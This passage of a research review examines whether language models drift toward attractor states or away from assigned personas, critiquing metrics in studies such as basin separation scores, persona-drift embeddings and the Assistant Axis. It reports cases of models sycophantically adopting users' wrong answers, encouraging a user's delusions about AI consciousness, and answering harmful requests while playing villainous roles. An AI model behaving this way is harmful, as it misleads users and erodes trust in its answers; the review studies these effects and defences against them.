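Comparing generations separates the effect of the format from that of the model's character fairly well. Anthropic kept the format almost constant, and the theme changed from consciousness to performance to uncertainty, so the theme must come mainly from training. The format better explains why the conversations kept degenerating. In some of them, the models began by inventing a small task but dropped it within a few turns, then either tried to end the exchange or fell into a loop. It seems most likely that the conversations degenerate because they lack a task or an exit,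 and that the trained character determines what the models then talk about. Anthropic is unsure whether the differences between generations amount to personalities or only to trained habits of style.

Copies that could leave the conversation did so before reaching the bliss state, so a strong preference for bliss probably doesn't explain why other copies reach it. There is some evidence that the model likes the state, since Claude Opus 4 described it as positive and joyous when Anthropic showed it the transcripts.

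### Does each model have its own end region?

In June 2026, Ko and Geiping extended the question to models from several companies with their 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as zoos and the death penalty. Each reply's embedding had 384 numbers, from which they subtracted the topic's average. Their main evidence that the final replies, or endpoints, form a separate region for each model is a "basin separation score":

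S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A).

W(A) is the spread of model A's endpoints, measured as their mean squared distance from their centre. The numerator, d²(A, B), is the mean squared distance between A's endpoints and those of B, the nearest other model. All the scores exceed 1, and Ko and Geiping read this as proof that the distance from each region to its nearest neighbour is greater than the region's own spread.

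A score above 1 is guaranteed, however. To see this, write each endpoint as its model's centre plus a deviation. The deviations within a model average to zero, so when we square the distances and average over all pairs, the cross terms vanish and

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + D²,

where D is the distance between the two centres. Dividing by W(A) gives

S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²)/W(A).

The score is therefore above 1 unless all of B's endpoints are exactly at A's centre. Two models with identical clusters of endpoints would each score 2, and four of the eight scores are below 2.

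The appendix gives two statistics that don't have this flaw. The centroid score replaces the numerator with the mean squared distance from B's endpoints to A's centre. This removes W(A) from the numerator and lowers the score by exactly 1, so identical clusters score 1. The F-ratio divides the variance among the eight models' centres by A's spread. The last column below shows the spread across topics at the final turn divided by the spread at turn 1.

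| Model | Basin score | Centroid score | F-ratio | Final spread / first spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 3.08 | 4.10 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 2.14 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.05 | 2.06 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.31 | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 1.31 |
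| Claude Opus (10 turns) | 1.84 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 2.59 |

Four centroid scores and five F-ratios are below 1, so for most of the models the endpoints are more spread out than the models' centres. The regions can still be separate, because in 384 dimensions two clouds of points can each be wide in many directions yet lie clearly apart along the line between their centres.

The F-ratios do support the weaker claim that the models differ in where their debates end on average, provided that debates on different topics can be treated as independent. If all the models' endpoints came from one distribution, centres computed from 20 topics each would still differ a little by chance, and the F-ratio would be about 1/20, or 0.05. The lowest value in the table is about ten times that.

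Ko and Geiping also report silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when points lie much closer to their own group than to any other. Grouping the endpoints by model gave a weak but statistically significant score of 0.07, and grouping them by topic gave −0.03. The low score for topic means little, because subtracting each topic's average had already removed most of what the replies on a topic share.

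### Would a fixed house style give the same endpoints?

Suppose that a model's reply is the sum of a part that depends on the topic, a part that reflects the model's habitual style, and random variation. The model has no memory, so nothing converges. The final replies would still group by model after the analyst subtracts the topic averages. They would also group by model if the debaters became neutral discussants, and they would land in the same region if the experimenter repeated a debate with three random seeds. Ko and Geiping ran both the neutral-discussant check and the repeated-seed check, and both results were what a fixed style would produce.

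Only change over the turns can provide evidence against a fixed style. Ko and Geiping's plots show all the models starting in a shared region and then separating. But the spread at turn 1 is exactly 0.3132 for six of the eight models, which would be very unlikely if each model had written its own text, so turn 1 is probably the opening statement that the experimenters supplied. In that case, the shared starting region would be an artefact, and the models' own first replies might already lie far apart. A plot that starts from those replies would show whether they do.

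The scores that another model gave each message are more informative. Commentary on the conversation itself rose from about 7 percent of Claude Haiku's argumentative moves in the early turns to 48 percent in the last ones. For GPT-4o mini, it rose only from about 1 to 3 percent, while social pleasantries without any argument rose from 2 to 51 percent. The models changed in different directions, so a constant style from the first turn can't be the whole explanation. Each model might still have a habitual way of behaving late in any long debate. Regenerating the late replies from only the latest message would help test this.

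Some measures had not settled by the last turn either. The replies kept moving away from the opening topic throughout the debates, even as their vocabulary narrowed. Word overlap between consecutive turns levelled off at 0.67 to 0.85 in the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron debates, but rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2 in the Grok and Claude debates. The GPT, Gemini and Nemotron debates would therefore count as settled if judged by wording, but not if judged by subject.

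### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping also paired different models, because a model that only repeated its own style would end in the same place whoever it talked to. On average, the final replies of two paired models were 23.6 percent closer together than the endpoints of each model's debates with itself. The figure ranged from 68 percent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3 percent for Grok and Gemini Flash, which ended slightly farther apart. Some of this closeness is expected because two models in one debate are answering the same transcript.

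To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping drew a line from each model's usual endpoint to its partner's and measured how far the model had moved along it. This distance, called the pull, is 0 if the model stayed at its own endpoint and 1 if it moved the full length of the line. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average pull, 0.67, and Claude Haiku the lowest, 0.27.

These values need a baseline above zero, for the same reason that measurement error can look like attraction in a regression. If a model's recorded endpoint happens to lie far from its partner's, a new run will on average land closer even if the partner has no influence. Let E(A) and E(B) be the variances of the two models' endpoints between runs on one topic, and D the distance between their average endpoints. The expected pull on A without any influence is then about

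E(A) / (D² + E(A) + E(B)).

When the variances are equal and D² is twice as large as either, this comes to 0.25, close to Haiku's value. A positive pull alone therefore doesn't show that a partner attracted a model. Ko and Geiping did estimate a chance level for movement at right angles to the line. They observed 0.82 against a chance level of 0.75, so most of that movement was ordinary variation between topics.

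The asymmetry is harder to attribute to chance. Random variation makes the less consistent model look more easily moved. Haiku's endpoints varied about four times as much as Gemini Flash's, so if the variation between repeated runs follows the same order, chance alone should make Haiku look more easily moved. But Gemini moved much further towards Haiku than Haiku did towards Gemini, with a difference in pull of 0.48. In 13 of the 17 pairings, the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero. The direction is less certain for other pairs, because in seven of the 17 it reversed when Ko and Geiping averaged the endpoints over topics before computing the pull.

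Such a pull is visible in the transcript of a debate about banning phones in schools, where Haiku kept asking whether the two models had really tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised the observation and began to analyse the conversation in the same way. Pairing a model with Haiku raised that model's share of commentary on the conversation by an average of 15 percentage points across partners. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen instead made their partners more flattering.

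A partner of this kind keeps disturbing the conversation, so the mixed debates show how far it can shift a model but not whether the model would return to its usual region once the disturbance stopped. An experimenter could test this by replacing Haiku with a second copy of Gemini halfway through. If the conversation then moved back to Gemini's usual region with Haiku's remarks still in the transcript, that would be good evidence of an attractor.

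The starting text may matter more than these averages suggest. Ko and Geiping cite Bricknell's 2026 LessWrong post, *mapping llm attractor states*, which found distinct clusters of end states for the model DeepSeek-V3 and could predict them from the input conversations. The model could have several attractors with separate basins, or its conversations could just keep the subject they started with. Either would make the clusters predictable, but starting many runs from texts between two inputs would distinguish the explanations. The end state should switch suddenly from one to the other if the basins are separate, and change gradually if conversations just keep their subject.

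### Hidden anchors

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) proposes a rival account in which each agent is pulled towards its own fixed opinion, and the group has no shared opinion towards which it moves. Three copies of a model, arranged in a ring, diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. Each gave probabilities for its top candidates, then revised them over five rounds after seeing one neighbour's answer. In classical models of opinion, each agent averages its view with its neighbours' views, and sometimes with its own first opinion, so no probability can rise above the highest initial value or fall below the lowest.

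Real runs broke this limit. The probability of the correct disease often rose above the value that any agent had started with. Pokharel and Dantu therefore added a hidden anchor b to the rule. For an agent with opinion x and a neighbour with opinion y,

x(t+1) = x(t) + α·(y(t) − x(t)) + β·(b − x(t)).

Here α is the strength of the neighbour's influence and β is the strength of the anchor's influence. Suppose an agent assigns the correct disease a probability of 0.4, its neighbour assigns 0.5, and the agent's anchor is 0.9. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.34, the agent's next value is 0.4 + 0.02 + 0.17 = 0.59, which is higher than either starting opinion. Without the anchor, it would be 0.42.

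The anchor model fitted the observed runs much better than averaging did, but its extra parameters would improve the fit regardless. The fairer test was to estimate the anchors from two runs on a case and predict the changes in a third. In the table, a score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction was no better than always predicting the average change.

| Model | Averaging with neighbours | With hidden anchors |
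|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | −0.94 |

Only the Llama results clearly support the idea. The anchors made predictions much worse for gpt-oss and made little difference on average for Qwen. Each anchor was also estimated and tested within the same case, so the test can't show that an anchor estimated on one disease would work for another.

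Even for Llama, the anchor may come from the repeated question rather than an inner belief. The software showed every agent the original question again in each round, and a model that rereads the same symptoms may keep reaching the same diagnosis. Removing the question after the first round would test this. If the agents still moved towards the anchor, the pull would have to come from the model and the transcript. If they moved towards the average of their opinions instead, the repeated question had been keeping them near the anchor.

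## Drift away from an assigned persona

Persona drift is a change in a model's character over the turns of a conversation. The character may come from a system prompt, which can tell a chatbot to play a vampire or a Socratic tutor, or from training, which produces the default Assistant. Prompted characters tend to gradually give way to the Assistant, while the Assistant drifts from its usual manner in some kinds of conversation.

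Researchers also use "drift" for other things. *CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) marks a turn as drift when the user asks for a new tone, such as a more casual version of a tweet, so a model that "drifts" there is following instructions. In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026), "persona drift" means losing track of the user's preferences.

### Probe questions and their baseline

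The simplest way to measure drift is to ask the same kind of question at different points in a conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, connected two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B with different system prompts and let them talk for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a probe question and scored the answer with a short program. For the prompt "Always reply in French", the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. Across 200 conversations, the copies followed their own prompts less as the rounds went on, and gradually began to follow their partners' prompts.

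Li and colleagues suggested that attention decay caused the drift. Attention is the set of weights a model gives to earlier tokens. In a smaller model, the share given to the system prompt stayed almost level within a turn and dropped sharply between turns. This shows only that attention to the prompt declines along with adherence to the persona, although a method that boosted this attention did help models keep following the prompt.

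A short program can recognise French, but not whether an answer still fits a worried 40-year-old nurse. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, therefore used text embeddings. They asked a simulated client three questions, about its values, how it copes with stress and what motivates it. They asked them before the conversation and again as it went on, in separate calls that left the conversation itself untouched. If A(t) is the answer at turn t and E(A) its embedding, then

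drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A(0)), E(A(t))),

where cos is the cosine similarity. To summarise a conversation, Luo and Laban computed the area under this curve. With probes at turns t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, the usual approximation is

area = Σ (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ) · (drift(tₖ) + drift(tₖ₊₁))/2.

The area contains little information about how the drift happened. Over 20 turns, a steady rise from 0 to 0.4, a constant drift of 0.2, and a sudden jump from 0 to 0.4 at turn 10 all have an area of 4.

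The distance also includes ordinary variation in wording. For embeddings of length 1, it equals half the squared straight-line distance between them. Write each embedding as the average for that point in the conversation, m(t), plus a random deviation with variance V(t). If the deviations are independent, the expected drift is

½·|m(t) − m(0)|² + ½·(V(0) + V(t)).

The second part is positive even if the persona has not changed. Two independent baseline answers are V(0) apart on average, so subtracting V(0) leaves only the real change, provided the wording varies as much at turn t as at baseline. If it does not, the analyst should subtract half of V(0) and half the distance between two answers at turn t. Suppose two baseline answers are 0.10 apart, two answers at turn 20 are 0.16 apart, and a baseline answer and a turn-20 answer are 0.14 apart. Subtracting only the baseline distance leaves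 a drift of 0.04, while the full correction leaves 0.01.

An uncorrected curve can also appear to reach an equilibrium when there is none. It starts at exactly 0 because the baseline answer is compared with itself. At the first probe, it jumps to the level of ordinary variation and stays there.

Luo and Laban's formula has no such correction. They asked the questions at temperature 0, where a second baseline answer would normally match the first. Even then, an irrelevant earlier exchange can change the wording when two tokens are almost equally likely, so the second baseline answer should follow a neutral conversation.

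The omission matters less for their main result, which compares two ways of presenting the transcript to the client. One used standard role labels, and the second labelled each agent's own turns SELF and the other agent's PARTNER. The new labels reduced drift on the stress question by 0.042 for GPT-4o-mini, but made no reliable difference on the motivation question for DeepSeek-V3.2. Human annotators found an agent slipping into its partner's role in 9 to 82 percent of conversations with the standard labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. Some apparent drift in conversations between two models may therefore be confusion about who said what.

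### Scores from a judge model

A judge model, which scores answers against written criteria, can assess character more directly than an embedding can, but the scores depend on the judge. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rated answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like) after long coding sessions. Its main judge found an average drift of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5 across 57 sessions. When the study used judges from five model families, the average was positive with some judges and negative with others. All five found more drift in Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so the scores are more useful for ranking models than for measuring how far one has drifted.

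### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues measured drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under five different system prompts per role. A judge model filtered out answers that did not express the role. For each role, they averaged the activations, the numbers the model computes internally, over all the tokens of the remaining answers. They did the same for answers in the model's normal manner. The Assistant Axis is the difference

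v = (average for normal answers) − (average over the roles the model fully adopted).

A reply's position is the projection of its average activations onto v, and a high value means that the reply is Assistant-like. When Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the roles, the direction of greatest variation had a cosine similarity with v above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

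The axis also affects behaviour. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim another identity, such as a human with years of work experience. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign the model a villainous role. However, all the persona directions together explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations on ordinary chats, so much about a reply can change while its position on the axis stays the same.

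Lu and colleagues tracked the position over time in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the user. For each combination of model and simulated user, they ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they ended up much further away. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. The average at each turn includes only the conversations that lasted that long, so a change in the average at late turns could partly reflect which conversations were left.

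In one philosophical conversation, the user kept insisting that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but later encouraged the user's delusions and dismissed the concerns of the user's family. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages while limiting how far the activations could move. With v scaled to length 1 and a minimum position τ, the rule for activations h is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

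where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. If the projection falls below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to bring it back up. Qwen then gave more measured answers. In a separate test, the rule cut harmful responses to persona-based prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four ability tests. It works as an outside force, however, so the result does not show that the model would have returned unaided.

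### Does the user or the model cause the drift?

In Lu and colleagues' regression, the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position but only about 10 percent of the variation in how that position changed. This does not settle whether the user causes the drift. The 15,000 messages cover all four subjects, and a message usually reveals its subject, so a model that ignored the user's wording could produce a similar pattern.

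Suppose a model's position averages 10 in coding conversations but slides from 6 to 2 over 15 turns in therapy conversations, whatever the user writes. Half the conversations are of each kind, and the position also varies randomly from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 2. The subject alone then explains about 65 percent of the variation in position, but less than 1 percent of the variation in how much the position changes from one reply to the next. All of the drift in this example comes from the model.

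A better regression would include the previous position, p(t − 1), along with a measure u(t) of how strongly the latest message pushes the model:

p(t) = c + s·p(t − 1) + k·u(t) + noise.

If s is 0, the position depends only on the latest message. If s is between 0 and 1, part of the previous position carries over, and the average position settles at (c + k·u)/(1 − s) when u is constant. The model is then pulled towards a level that depends on the user, so an internal pull and a response to the user can both be present. Fitting this equation separately for each subject would avoid mistaking differences between subjects for an effect of the message.

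A more direct test keeps the last message the same and varies the history before it. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persistent Personas?* with seven models and eight fictional characters. They generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds in which the user's messages came from a fixed list, so the user could not react to the model or become more insistent. They cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one.

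As the dialogues grew longer, the answers matched the character's personality less and came to resemble those of the same model without a persona. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers had fallen by 41 percent. The final question was the same at every depth, so the latest message alone cannot explain the change. The dialogues also fit within the context window, so the persona description was not cut off.

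Luz de Araujo and colleagues interpret this as a return to default behaviour. An attractor at the Assistant character could cause such a return, but so could a system prompt whose influence weakens as other text accumulates. The model would then behave as it would have without the prompt, even if there were no attractor. The type of text matters too. Fidelity fell faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character, and differences in length did not explain the gap.

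### Four curves that look alike

Drift can follow four kinds of curve. They are easiest to tell apart in individual conversations where the experimenter controls the user's side.

| Curve | While the user keeps pushing equally hard | After the user stops |
|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | The model moves by about the same amount each turn | It stays where it is, or keeps going if the user was not the cause |
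| Levelling off | Each step is smaller than the last | It gradually approaches the level that suits the new messages |
| Forced response | It moves once, then stays put | It returns at the next reply |
| Switching | It stays put, then jumps at an unpredictable turn | It stays in the new state until another jump |

Averaging over many conversations can make abrupt switches look like gradual drift that levels off. Suppose each conversation has a 10 percent chance per turn of permanently dropping the persona. The share that have dropped it after t turns is 1 − 0.9^t, which is 41 percent after 5 turns, 65 percent after 10 and 88 percent after 20. This curve rises smoothly and flattens out, even though each conversation that dropped the persona did so in a single turn.

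Dongre and colleagues argue that drift levels off at an equilibrium. Besides the customer-service conversations, they tested a task in which a model kept rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user asked more and more insistently for informality. Over eight turns, the difference between the model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 fluctuated without growing steadily. This is some evidence against a steady trend and against drift that grows in proportion to the pressure.

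The evidence of settling from Dongre and colleagues is weaker. They illustrate convergence with a cumulative average, which flattens for any series that fluctuates around a fixed mean. At turn 8, a new value moves the average only an eighth of the way toward it. Two models can also differ by a constant amount from the first turn, without ever approaching an equilibrium.

Ding and colleagues found drift that appeared early and then stopped growing. They took snapshots of real coding sessions, one of them 9,643 agent steps long, and asked a copy of the model questions such as "What's your favorite programming language?" A fresh model usually said that it had no preferences, while a drifted one might choose Python. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drift gap is

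gap = (average score after filler) − (average score after the real session),

which removes the effect of length and, on average, of ordinary variation in wording.

In the tests on one long session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30 on the 0-to-3 scale. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had similar effects, so the order of events in a session does not seem to matter much. The gap looks more like a response to real coding work in the context than a gradual movement towards an end state. Summarising old text to save space did not reset the drift, and the average change over 169 summaries was −0.03.

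These models read transcripts partly written by other models, so the experiment does not show how each model would drift in its own session. Some newer models still show the effect: in tests added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

Related kinds of drift show signs of switching. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports that an assistant departed from its intended function, boundaries or process in 455 of 4,338 replies. These replies formed 214 episodes, with an average length of 2.1 replies. If every reply had the same independent chance of drifting, the average would be about 1.1. Some of the difference must come from a minority of sessions with frequent drift. Still, most episodes were short, and in most types of session drift was most common in the later middle, not at the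 end, which does not fit a steady trend.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) studied whether models adopt an answer that a user keeps pushing. In 2,453 conversations, the model endorsed that answer at the end. It had first endorsed it after one push in 84 percent of these conversations, after two in 9 percent and after three in 7 percent. This pattern fits an immediate response to the user, or an early switch that then persists. A slow build-up of pressure would have produced more late changes.

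### What happens when the pressure stops

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested return directly, though with factual answers instead of personas. A user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Shnaidman measured how much of the effect remained:

gap = P(wrong answer after the reset) − P(wrong answer without any pressure).

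The experiment tested seven open models on two sets of 500 questions, making 14 combinations. After a request to ignore the pressure, Mistral-7B's gap was 0.25 on one set and 0.66 on the other. Retractions, stronger instructions and requests to check the answer each met the criteria for full recovery in only two or three of the 14 combinations. Deleting the pressure from the transcript restored normal behaviour in all 14. In a smaller test, removing the pressure one turn at a time helped gradually, but the model returned to its baseline only when all of it was gone.

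Dialogue length did not explain the effect. The false claims usually kept influencing the answer while they remained in the context. Recovery after their deletion does not require an attractor, because the model no longer has the claims in its context. Adding reliable evidence raised accuracy from 37 to 93 percent with the false claims still present, but the evidence itself pushed the models toward the correct answer. Shnaidman tested the models immediately after the reset, so a slower return over many neutral turns remains possible.

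Models sometimes take back a concession later in a conversation. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, some simulated users changed mood from turn to turn. In those conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 had by turn 4 dropped 56 percent of the concessions it made at turn 2 or 3. But its endorsement of users' personal choices also fell from 85 to 30 percent when their mood turned from joy to despair, so the reversals may be responses to new messages rather than a return to an earlier position.

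Ding and colleagues' remedy for drift has the same problem. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored Assistant-like answers in nearly all the models. However, the reminder included the words "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which comes close to dictating the answer to a question about the model's favourite programming language.

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies comes closest to showing a persona return. They told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its position moved far from the Assistant end of the axis. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, Qwen's position returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier harmful questions, but it now refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an "Assistant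 attractor".

The original instruction was still in the transcript, so forgetting does not explain the change. But Lu and colleagues' analysis found that how-to questions push models towards the Assistant, so the user's questions may have pushed Qwen back. The refused request was also new, and Qwen might have refused it if it had come earlier. An experimenter could compare two sets of conversations, one with the broker instruction and one without, that continue with the same neutral messages. Every few turns, the experimenter would copy each conversation and ask the same harmful question in the copy. If the two sets gave increasingly similar answers while the instruction stayed in the context, that would be evidence that Qwen returns to the Assistant. Repeating the test with neutral messages that do not ask for help would show whether Qwen returns even when no request calls for the Assistant.
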